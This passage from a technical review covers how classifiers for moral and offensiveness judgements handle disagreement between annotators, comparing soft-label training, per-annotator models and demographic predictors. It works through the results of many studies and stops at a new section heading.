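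On the two moral foundations datasets, majority training made the model's predictions too certain, and soft-label training made them too uncertain by a similar amount. On Reddit, the soft-label model's predictions were uncertain even for comments on which the annotators agreed. A developer who used this uncertainty to choose divisive comments for a human moderator would therefore also send some that aren't divisive.

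Falk and Lapesa also trained flan-t5, a language model that writes its answer as text, on every individual label. On Reddit, its F1 against the majority labels was 0.495, compared with 0.643 after training on majority labels, and its answers were further from the annotators' shares. The two losses have the same optimum, but training may not reach it. The same model did better when they asked it to write how many of 30 annotators would choose each label. On all three datasets, this version served the worst-served annotators better than training on majority labels did.

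### Hate speech, abuse and politeness

Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains in *Perspectives in Play*. They trained two classifiers on hate speech, abuse of chatbots, irony, and the stance of news articles. Only the first two tasks are close to moral judgement. On hate speech, soft labels raised RoBERTa's F1, averaged over the two labels, from 48.6 to 72.3 out of 100.

Most of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline. The majority labelled about 91.5% of the test posts "not hateful", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 47.8. The majority-trained model had therefore learned almost nothing about hateful posts. Soft labels may have helped because they include single "hateful" votes on posts that the majority labelled "not hateful", which gives the model more examples of a rare label. Weighting the rare label more heavily might have helped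 just as much. On abuse, soft labels raised one classifier's score from 45.1 to 57.7 and lowered the other's from 61.2 to 49.0.

Muscato and colleagues also report that soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators' shares on every task, but the size of the improvement is doubtful. One model trained on majority labels has a reported distance of 0.694 on hate speech, about the largest value the measure can take with natural logarithms, yet it matched the majority on 91% of posts. The researchers also left out every item without a majority, where a single label loses the most information about the votes. And they made the soft labels with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each number and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a three-to-two vote, this gives the majority label 0.73 instead of its actual share of 0.6.

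Singh and colleagues kept the actual shares as labels and ran a cleaner comparison, with ten training runs for each condition. Of their three datasets, the closest to moral judgement covers politeness, a social norm, and has an average of 6.7 annotators per text. On that dataset, soft labels reduced the divergence between the model's predictions and the annotators' shares from 0.430 to 0.361, while accuracy stayed at 52%. They report an average reduction of 32% across the three datasets, but the reductions calculated from their results are 16% for politeness, 13% for inference between sentences and 32% for photographs, an average of about 20%.

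### Discourse relations and wider comparisons

Yung and colleagues compare training on soft labels with training a model that receives each annotator's identity. Their annotators labelled the unstated links between sentences, not moral judgements, and each item had about ten labels. The distances below are half of those reported in the study, to put them on the same scale as the distances for moral foundations.

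| Training | Distance with 5 categories | Distance with 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Soft label | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Individual labels with identities | 0.18 | 0.59 |

With five categories, the model with identities came closest to the annotators' shares by this measure, although the soft-label model did slightly better on cross-entropy. The model with identities also had an advantage, because at test time it was given the identities of the ten people who had labelled each item. With 17 categories, soft labels were clearly better, probably in part because the annotators' answers were inconsistent. A yes-or-no question about offensiveness is more like the five-category case, and a scheme with ten moral foundation labels falls between the two.

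Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets. According to the first version of their study (2025), training on soft labels or on individual labels often did best. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that such scores measure only whether a model's probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each label, not whether the model makes good decisions. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), soft labels gave much better probabilities but did not raise F1, which scores the labels a model predicts.

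Better probabilities don't guarantee fairer results either. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that preserving disagreement in training improved fairness only "under certain configurations".

### Noisy shares from few annotators

A soft label estimates how a larger population would answer, and the estimate is poor when there are few annotators. If 60% of the public would call a tweet offensive, exactly three of five randomly chosen annotators will call it offensive only 35% of the time. A majority will call it inoffensive 32% of the time, and all five will agree 9% of the time.

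Many tweets in the moral foundations corpus have only three annotators, so their soft labels can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A view that 10% of people hold would usually be missing from these labels, and where it did appear, it would look at least three times as common as it is. These errors average out if the model learns from many similar tweets, but they do more harm if it is large enough to memorise each tweet's target.

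Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the effect of noisy shares on photographs of animals and vehicles. They drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 human labels for each training photo, then scored the models against the full set of human answers. With five labels per photo, the loss was 0.586 for soft-label training and 0.560 for training on one randomly drawn label per epoch. Random draws and two variants that went through the drawn labels in turn all beat soft labels at every number of annotators, but with only five training runs per comparison, no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. When they trained on the full shares, soft labels and random draws had similar losses (0.510 and 0.505), both far lower than the loss for majority labels (0.728).

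Changing the labels may have helped by reducing memorisation, since a fixed soft label has the same sampling error in every epoch. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for 50 epochs instead of one, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, built soft labels from annotators' confidence and second choices as well as their first choices. Someone who is 70% sure that a tweet is offensive could then contribute 0.7 to that label and 0.3 to the other. This helped on tasks that Wu and colleagues consider objective. On moral questions, it would mix each annotator's uncertainty with disagreement between annotators. Five people who are each 60% sure that a tweet is offensive would produce the same soft label as three who are certain that it is and two who are certain that it isn't.

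### The same splits from different people

Even a perfectly accurate soft label doesn't show which annotators disagreed. For example, two datasets could each contain 1,000 tweets labelled by the same five people, A to E, with every tweet split three to two in favour of "offensive", so that every soft label is 60% "offensive". D and E could be the dissenters on every tweet in the first dataset, while in the second each of the ten possible pairs dissents on 100 tweets.

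| | D and E always dissent | Dissenters change |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label for "offensive" on every tweet | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest possible loss per tweet | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Tweets on which D and E agree | 1,000 | 400 |
| Tweets on which A and D agree | 0 | 400 |
| Tweets on which D is outvoted | 1,000 | 400 |
| Tweets on which A is outvoted | 0 | 400 |

Soft labels record the share of annotators who chose each label, but not who chose it. Two datasets with the same tweets and the same shares therefore give the developer identical training data and the same model. This is true even if, in one dataset, two people hold a consistent standard that the filter always overrules, while in the other everyone is overruled equally often.

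If some annotators disagree with the rest only about tweets on politicians, a soft-label model can learn from the text that those tweets divide people. But it can't learn whether the people who tolerate insults to politicians also tolerate jokes about religion. Suppose 40% of annotators accept each kind of tweet. The soft labels are the same whether those are the same people, in which case 40% accept both kinds, or the two opinions are unrelated, in which case only 16% do.

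Common scores for soft labels can hide the problem, because a model does well on them by predicting how much annotators disagree. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), a team's paper from the competition on learning from disagreement, made this criticism. In the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues set separate tasks for predicting the soft label and predicting each annotator's answer. A model that gives annotators A and D the same answer can do perfectly on the first task for all 1,000 tweets, but in the dataset where D always dissents, it will be wrong about either A or D on every tweet.

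## Training a model to predict each annotator

Unlike a soft-label model, an annotator model takes the annotator's identity as input along with the text, and it predicts that annotator's label. For the tweet about Democrats, it could give "offensive" a high probability for annotators A, B and C and a low probability for D and E.

Most annotator models combine a representation of the text, which all annotators share, with something specific to the annotator. The shared part is usually a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns a text x into a vector h(x), a list of 768 numbers in the standard version. If sₐ is the part specific to annotator a, the prediction is

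p(y | x, a) = softmax(f(h(x), sₐ))

where f produces one score (a logit) for each label and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, aⱼ)

summed over every pair of an item i and an annotator j who labelled it. Pairs without a label contribute nothing.

If a model has to give all five annotators of the tweet the same probability, its total loss on their labels can't fall below 3.37, which is five times the minimum average loss of 0.673 per label for a three-to-two split. An annotator model can bring the loss close to zero, but it may do so by memorising the five labels. It will predict D's answers to new tweets only if D's dissent follows a pattern.

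### A separate output layer for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output layer, or head. BERT converts each post into a vector. Each head multiplies that vector by its own weights, adds its own constants and applies a softmax. With two possible labels, a head has 1,538 parameters. Training on a post updates only the heads of the people who labelled it, but all of their labels also help to update BERT. If developers need a single answer, they can use the most common prediction across all the heads.

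The design was tested on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had each labelled about 4,800 of the posts as hate speech or not.

| Model | F1 against majority labels | F1 against individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate BERT for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
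| Shared BERT, one head per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

Sharing BERT helped because each head benefits from posts that its own annotator never labelled. The results don't show how much knowing who was labelling helped, because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not score the majority-trained model against individual annotators' labels. Separate heads improved predictions of the majority label, but they also changed the kinds of errors. The majority-trained model found 69% of hateful posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were hateful. With separate heads, both figures were about 60%. A moderator who mainly wants to avoid missing hate speech might prefer the majority-trained model.

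Disagreement between the heads tracked disagreement between the annotators better than the single-output model's uncertainty did. But a model trained only to predict how much annotators would disagree did about as well, so developers who only want to find divisive posts don't need a head for each annotator.

Each annotator's head needs many labels from that annotator. In an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, 29 had given fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had given fewer than 100. On average, annotators marked fear in 1.6% of texts, so someone with 100 labels would have marked it once or twice, and some heads had no positive examples. The heads scored higher than a model trained on majority labels on two of six emotions, and on four after Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than 1,000 labels, although the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

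For datasets with thousands of annotators, they suggest grouping people who agree and giving each group its own head. They also suggest keeping only the heads that perform best, but warn that removing heads for disagreeing with the majority could marginalise minority views even more than majority voting does.

### Annotator layers and embeddings

An annotator model can get by with far fewer parameters per person. Ren and colleagues built one for the Twitter corpus of moral foundations, with a separate classifier for each foundation and three possible answers: virtue, vice or absent. In its simplest version, BERT's vector produces three logits that are the same for everyone, and the model adds three numbers that it has learned for the annotator:

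l′ = Wh(x) + b + Bₐ

Here W and b are shared, and Bₐ holds annotator a's biases (in the statistical sense). For 23 annotators, this adds 69 parameters. A penalty keeps the average bias close to zero. Otherwise, the model could raise everyone's bias and lower b by the same amount without changing any prediction.

Suppose the shared logits for the tweet about Democrats are −1.0 for care, 1.0 for harm and 1.2 for absent. (These numbers are invented.) An annotator who marks harm readily might have biases of −0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and one who marks it sparingly might have biases of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3.

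| | Care | Harm | Absent | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared logits | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | |
| Probabilities without biases | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.52 | absent |
| Logits for the ready annotator | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | |
| Probabilities for the ready annotator | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.34 | harm |
| Logits for the sparing annotator | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| Probabilities for the sparing annotator | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.68 | absent |

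For the ready annotator, the biases multiply the odds of harm against absent by e^0.8, or about 2.2, on every tweet, regardless of topic. The model can therefore represent someone who sees harm more often than others do, but not someone who sees it only in attacks on religion.

The more flexible version shortens BERT's vector to 256 numbers and gives each annotator a full set of weights for them, so different features of a text can matter to different annotators. It uses 771 parameters per annotator and is nearly the same as giving each annotator a separate head.

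Annotator embeddings fall between these two versions. Each annotator is represented by a learned vector, just as BERT represents a text by a vector, and all annotators share the layers that use it. People who label alike can end up with similar vectors, so the model can learn about one of them from the other's labels. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian et al., 2024) uses this approach.

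What an embedding can express depends on how the model combines it with the text. If the model adds the embedding eₐ to the text vector and then applies one linear layer, the result is

W(h(x) + eₐ) + b = Wh(x) + b + Weₐ

The last term is the same for every text, so this embedding adds nothing beyond the three biases above. To represent an annotator who reacts differently to different subjects, the model must let the two vectors interact, for example by passing them through a non-linear layer together.

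### Showing a language model the annotator's past labels

A language model can also predict an annotator's label from a prompt that contains examples that person has already labelled. The information specific to the annotator is then in the prompt rather than in learned parameters. Two teams used this method in the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement. The competition's four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference between sentences, but not moral judgements.

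Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B without further training. They gave each model ten examples the annotator had already labelled and had it predict the annotator's label for a new item. They compared two ways of choosing the ten examples. The first picked items similar to the new one while avoiding near-duplicates. It scored each candidate as 0.7 times its similarity to the new item minus 0.3 times its similarity to the closest example already chosen. The second picked examples whose labels matched the annotator's usual mix.

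The choice between similar items and representative labels made little difference. GPT-4o's error rates on irony were 29.4% and 30.0% respectively, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. The other two models did worse on irony than always guessing that label, which Ignatev and colleagues attribute to weak support for some of the dataset's nine languages.

Ignatev and colleagues read through the predictions and found that the models reproduced annotators' labelling habits well. One annotator of paraphrases used the score 0 much more than the others. The models did the same when predicting that annotator's scores, and never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. The models did worse on items that looked straightforward but divided annotators. In one exchange, somebody reminisces about old Indian coins and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than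 half of the annotators found this ironic, but the models often predicted unanimous agreement on items of this kind. Ignatev and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to make language models fully reflect a plurality of views. A few models, ten examples per prompt and a reading of selected items are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a model specifically to learn from such examples. They started with Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and followed three steps.

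1. They trained it on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, all in one format: a description of the task, then inputs with their outputs. Only the outputs counted towards the loss.
2. They trained it on the competition's data. Every training sequence contained labels from a single annotator, so the model practised using that person's earlier labels to predict the later ones.
3. To predict a new label, they filled the prompt with as many of the annotator's past labels as would fit, between 16 and 35 on average depending on the dataset, and read off the model's probability for each possible answer.

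They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table converts their sarcasm and paraphrase scores into points on the scales the annotators used.

| Version | Irony: wrong predictions | Sarcasm: average error (scale 1 to 6) | Paraphrase: average error (scale −5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 31.6% | 1.20 | 3.62 |
| Full system | 28.9% | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| One past label in the prompt | 30.5% | 0.93 | 2.16 |
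| Without step 1 | 30.3% | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| Without step 2 | 31.6% | 0.96 | 1.23 |

Past labels mattered on all three datasets. On the paraphrase dataset, the model's error nearly doubled when the prompt included only one past label, even though the prompt also contained the annotator's identifier. The model had trained on hundreds of labels from each of the four annotators, so it could in principle have used the identifier to apply what it had learned about each person. Training on the competition's data helped on irony and sarcasm, which have hundreds of annotators, but not significantly on the smaller datasets. Removing the annotators' background information made almost no difference.

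On irony, the full system made less than 10% fewer errors than always guessing the most frequent label, so seeing about 16 of a person's past labels helped only a little in predicting what they would find ironic. Prediction was also slow. The irony test set took 23.5 hours on one high-end processor, about 4.5 seconds per label, although Sorensen and Choi say they hadn't optimised the process.

### Annotators who weren't in the training data

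A content filter serves people who never labelled anything for it, so it matters what each design does with a newcomer.

| Design | Labels needed per annotator | What happens with a new annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Separate head | Hundreds or thousands, more if the label is rare | Developers must add a head and train it |
| Bias layer | Enough to estimate how often the person uses each label | Zero biases give the average annotator's answer until labels arrive |
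| Embedding | Enough to place the person among the other annotators | Developers can keep the rest of the model fixed and fit one vector |
| Past labels in the prompt | Tens | The new person's labels go into the prompt, with no training |

The last column describes what the designs allow, but there is little evidence that they predict new annotators' labels well. Sorensen and Choi call adapting to new people a potential advantage but did not test it. The tests of heads and annotator layers involved people whose labels were in the training data.

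*Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, an earlier paper by Plepi and colleagues, treats Reddit users who judged other people's conflicts as annotators. About 13,000 users gave some 210,000 verdicts, or 16 each on average. That is too few to train a head for each person, so the researchers compared methods of personalising the model, including some that represent users by what they had written elsewhere on Reddit. These methods can represent a user who has never given a verdict, but they rely on a person's other posts revealing something about their moral judgements, and they involve profiling people from text they wrote for other purposes.

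### Results on moral foundations

Ren and colleagues ran the most direct test on moral content. Their baseline was BERT trained on the same individual labels, but without information about which annotator gave each one. They divided the data into five parts and kept all the labels for a tweet in the same part, so the test measured how well a model predicted known annotators' labels on new tweets. The table gives macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for virtue, vice and absent.

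| Foundation | No annotator information | Biases | Linear layer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Average, as reported | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

(The five scores in the biases column actually average 66.6.)

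Most of these large gains came from the moral labels, because all three models were already good at recognising when a foundation was absent. For the virtue of purity, F1 rose from 33.5 to 60.0.

Ren and colleagues link the pattern to annotators' lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity, where modelling individuals should help most. The results fit that account for authority and purity but hardly for loyalty, where the gain was about the same as for care. The baseline also scored lowest on authority and purity, so it had more room to improve there.

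### Moral views or labelling habits?

To test what the biases captured, Ren and colleagues replaced them with a simple statistic, the rate at which each annotator used a label divided by the rate for all annotators. Someone who marked purity twice as often as average would get a 2 for that label. The statistic did about as well as the learned biases.

They reply that the biases still capture more than label frequencies, because the two differ in size even though they mostly push predictions in the same direction. This argument is weak. The rest of the network trains alongside the biases and can compensate for their size, and if the extra structure doesn't improve predictions, there is little reason to think it means anything. The four-point gain from the biases may reflect only how often each person uses each label.

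A labelling habit can still be part of a moral view. Someone who often marks harm may notice suffering that others overlook, but they may also have a loose idea of the category. Someone who often answers "absent" may be cautious or tired. Habits varied among four annotators who had labelled similar tweets. Two favoured "absent" for both care and fairness. The other two marked harm readily and the virtue of care rarely, but for fairness one favoured "absent" and the other favoured the virtue label. A general reluctance to label can't explain their difference on fairness, but different readings of the guidelines could.

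The linear layer's further gain of about six points can't come from fixed habits alone, because the layer lets an annotator's tendencies vary with the text. It could still come from a misunderstanding that affects one kind of tweet. For example, if a single person gave all of the roughly 1,600 outvoted authority labels in the hate speech tweets, an annotator model could learn to reproduce them whether that person had a broad view of authority or had misread the instructions.

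The annotators had filled in questionnaires about their politics and moral values. Researchers could use the answers to check whether people who care more about purity also have a higher bias for it, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to them.

### Annotators who share no items

Another weakness of the corpus for this purpose is that groups of its annotators labelled entirely different tweets. Of the six topics that Álvarez and Araque used, for example, the three people who labelled the tweets about Hurricane Sandy labelled none of the tweets about the other five.

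This makes it hard to compare people across groups. If the hurricane annotators mark harm more often than others, they may be more sensitive to harm, or hurricanes may simply do more harm. BERT can recognise the topic from the text, so the model could raise its shared score for harm on all hurricane tweets by 1 and lower the three annotators' biases by 1 without changing its predictions for those annotators. Both solutions fit the labels equally well, so the penalties on the parameters determine which one the model favours. Comparisons between people in the same group are safer, which is why Ren and colleagues chose four annotators who had seen similar tweets.

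The same gap causes problems when developers want one answer for everybody. Ren and colleagues had their model predict labels for all 23 annotators on every tweet, averaged the probabilities and chose the most likely label. They compared the results with those of BERT trained directly on aggregated labels. The version with biases did about as well as BERT, but the linear version did substantially worse, and it tended to fall furthest behind BERT where it had gained most on individual labels.

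They take this as a warning that a good score on aggregated labels can hide variation between people. Their more specific explanation is that most of the 23 predictions concern people who never labelled tweets on that topic. In this situation, a linear layer has hundreds of parameters that could be wrong, while a bias layer has only three. On this explanation, the fall mainly reflects the difficulty of predicting people's answers to unfamiliar material, and doesn't show that the aggregated labels were poor.

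### Too few labels and distinct opinions

Before Ren and colleagues, Álvarez and Araque trained a separate BERT for each annotator and topic in the Twitter corpus. One annotator had labelled only 94 of the All Lives Matter tweets, and that person's model had an F1 of 13.5, compared with 64.7 for a model trained on majority labels. They attribute the worst results mainly to a shortage of data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because another annotator had about 3,450 labels on the same topic and their model reached only 26.2. This second annotator's models for Black Lives Matter and the election also scored far below the majority-trained ones. The annotator may have labelled inconsistently, or used distinctions that BERT couldn't pick up from the text.

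Álvarez and Araque then added the annotator models' predictions to the text of each tweet and trained another BERT to predict the majority label. F1 rose on every topic, from 64.7 to 88.7 on All Lives Matter and from 15.8 to 66.0 on the hate speech tweets. These gains are hard to trust because Álvarez and Araque don't report whether the annotator models had already been trained on the same tweets. If the models had, their predictions would partly repeat the labels that determined the majority, and the final model's input would already contain much of the answer.

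*iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* reports a clearer failure. Like Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, the team used a model with a separate output head for each annotator. They compared it with an ordinary single-output BERT. The table shows F1 against majority labels and cross-entropy against soft labels (lower cross-entropy is better).

| Dataset | Annotators | F1, single output | F1, heads | Cross-entropy, single output | Cross-entropy, heads |
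|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | 6 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Misogyny in Arabic tweets | 3 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 8 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Offensive tweets | more than 800 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.28 |

In the dataset of offensive tweets, which includes the tweet about Democrats, annotators labelled 66 tweets each on average, and some labelled only one. About 40 of those 66 would be in the training set, and 91% of the annotators had no labels in at least one of the training, development and test sets. This is too little data to expect a separate head for each annotator to work.

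Predicting each annotator worked poorly on the Arabic dataset, although the data had seemed well suited to it. The annotators described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man, and all three labelled every tweet. The team's explanations include the size of the training set, which had only 657 tweets, compared with tens of thousands in the earlier work. The three heads may also have required conflicting changes to the shared part of the network, since the features that best predict the conservative's labels may differ from those that best predict the liberal's. Adding another hidden layer helped, which suggests that the original network was too simple to separate the three views.

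These results don't establish that annotator models fail when people hold distinct opinions. The team scored only majority and soft labels, not how well each head predicted its own annotator. The training also seems to have gone wrong. F1, as the team measured it, equals accuracy on a yes-or-no question, so the heads were right on fewer than half of the Brexit and offensive tweets. The reported learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, appears to be about 2,000 times lower than the one Ren and colleagues used for BERT, so the model may have barely trained and would then have done badly whether or not its annotators agreed.

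## Predicting moral judgements from group membership and values

An annotator model needs labels from each person whose answers it predicts, but most people a content filter serves will never supply any. Developers may still know something about them, such as their age, country or politics. In *PERSEVAL*, Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) propose testing models on users none of whom annotated the training data. They point out that a model can't infer a new user's preferences if it has neither labels nor background information from that user.

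Groups such as women and men, or Brazilians and Germans, may judge the same posts differently on average, but knowing a person's group may barely improve a guess about their answer.

### How a real difference can predict almost nothing

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men judge a post, and 600 of the women and 520 of the men call it offensive. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples, so the groups almost certainly differ. Yet the best guess for each person is "offensive" whether or not we know their gender, and it is right 56% of the time either way. A model that outputs probabilities can use gender to predict 0.60 for women and 0.52 for men instead of 0.56 for everyone, but this only reduces its average log loss from 0.686 to 0.683.

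Comparing the groups' majority labels can make a small difference look large. Suppose that on each of 100 posts, 55% of women and 45% of men answer "offensive". The two majority labels then differ on every post, but a randomly chosen woman would disagree with a randomly chosen man on 50.5% of posts and with another woman on 49.5%. Knowing someone's gender raises the accuracy of a guess about their answer from 50% to 55%. By comparison, when Abercrombie and colleagues questioned crowd workers twice, the workers repeated their own answers on about 74% of contentious tweets.

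The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual does from how a group behaves on average. The sociologist W. S. Robinson described the problem in 1950, and Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) apply it to labelling in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They note that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

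### Regions and moral values in D3CODE

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on group differences. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions and asked each to rate 40 English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The participants also completed a questionnaire that measures how much weight a person gives to each of the six foundations in the revised moral foundations theory. Its 36 statements include "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard".

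Ratings varied between countries, with China, Brazil and Egypt standing out. In one comment, the writer asked whether Americans' growing support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage "change[s] God's law an iota". Most raters found it offensive in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian cultural sphere, but not in the other four regions. Such examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a regional majority can rest on as few as three people. If every region were evenly divided on a comment, the eight majorities would still split four against four about 27% of the time.

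Davani and colleagues also sorted the participants into six clusters by moral profile. No cluster matched a region, although the people who endorsed all six values most strongly came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. The researchers then compared agreement within each region or cluster with agreement between its members and everyone else. The agreement figures in the table are corrected for chance.

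| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| China and culturally related countries | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Moral cluster: low on purity, moderate on the rest | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.46 |
| Moral cluster: lowest on most values | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

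Six of the eight regions had a ratio significantly above 1, but only three still did after correction for multiple tests. Among the moral clusters, only the one low on purity had a ratio significantly above 1. The people who least endorsed the moral statements agreed with each other less than with outsiders, so rejecting the same values didn't lead them to the same judgements.

Xu and Jurgens cite Davani and others for the claim that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. These agreement figures don't support the claim, since regions were generally more distinct than moral clusters. But they don't refute it either, because sorting people into six clusters discards most of what the questionnaire measured.

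Agreement was very low in every group. North Americans agreed with each other more than with outsiders, but their agreement was only 0.14, which means they disagreed among themselves nearly as much as chance would predict. As in the numerical example, the differences between groups are real but small compared with the differences within them. The figures are low partly because Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments for being likely to divide people. They also admitted only people who reported good English, who may be unusual in countries where few people speak it.

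### Beliefs, politics and the content being judged

The same annotator attitudes can lower toxicity ratings for one kind of text and raise them for another. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated how toxic posts were. Annotators who were more conservative, or who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to see less toxicity than others did in anti-Black posts and more in posts written in African American English.

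The two effects go in opposite directions, so averaging over both kinds of post could hide these differences. A model that shifts an annotator's score by the same amount on every text, like the simplest annotator layer in Ren and colleagues' experiments, couldn't represent them. Identity can also matter more when a text attacks the annotator's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other annotators did.

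Political differences may also be easier to measure than demographic ones. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, collected about 82,000 ratings of political images from 5,575 American adults. The ratings express attitudes to the images, not moral verdicts. Sirotkina randomly split each group in half and calculated the gap between groups twice for each image, once from each set of halves. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.74 for the gap between Democrats and Republicans, compared with 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender, so most of the apparent age and gender gaps on individual images were sampling noise.

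The age groups were small, often seven to ten people per image, which accounts for some of that noise. Demographic gaps also reversed direction between topics such as guns and LGBTQ+ rights. When Sirotkina used individual ratings to estimate how people's attributes interacted with the images' content, predictions of which images would divide young from old improved considerably. However, a model could predict these group differences well and still predict individuals' ratings badly.

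### Do demographics improve predictions about individuals?

Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 with toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, who had each labelled about 22 comments. They started with Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' model, which has a separate head for each annotator, and used RoBERTa as the shared part. They then added a layer for each demographic group, so that, for example, all women's predictions passed through one layer and all men's through another.

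The extra layers add about 590,000 parameters per group, which might improve predictions even if the groups were meaningless. As a control, the researchers trained the same model after randomly shuffling people between groups while keeping the groups' relative sizes. The table gives macro F1 (out of 100) on individual labels for some of the groups.

| Group | Annotators | Heads only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
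|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,450 | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Men | 2,116 | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1,861 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.34 | 64.70 | 62.77 |
| Bachelor's degree | 1,879 | 66.16 | 66.23 | 66.80 |

Orlikowski and colleagues found that using annotators' real groups worked no better overall than using shuffled ones, and no group showed a significant gain. The largest apparent gains were in small groups whose scores varied widely between training runs.

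The experiment shows that demographics add little once a model has been trained on about 17 of a person's labels. It doesn't show whether demographics help with someone who has given no labels, because every annotator had a head trained on their labels. The researchers also tested one attribute at a time, so they could have missed a pattern specific to, say, older women without degrees.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both gaps. They combined five datasets on how people perceive intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with the annotator's identification number; and the text with both.

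When the test contained new texts but annotators seen in training, demographics improved predictions slightly on all five tasks. Annotators' identification numbers improved predictions much more, and adding demographics to the numbers gave no substantial further improvement, which matches Sorensen and Choi's finding for background information. When the test annotators were new, demographics barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

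If the model had learned how young women tend to judge offensiveness, that pattern should have carried over to young women it hadn't seen in training. To see what it had learned instead, the researchers compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with annotators who shared a common one. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 without a degree. Demographics helped mainly with the unique annotators and brought no consistent or substantial gain for those with common profiles. The man's four attributes identify him, so the model can use them to recall how he labelled other texts.

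Orlikowski and colleagues also raise the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly. That could explain the gains for unique profiles, but not why demographics did not help with new annotators.

The failure may be partly due to how few people the model learned from. On four of the five tasks, the training set for new annotators contained between 86 and 354 people, and a model can't estimate small differences between groups precisely from so few, however many labels each person gives. But the sentiment task had 1,036 training annotators and still showed no useful gain. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a contrary result from an earlier experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

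### NUTMEG's separate truths

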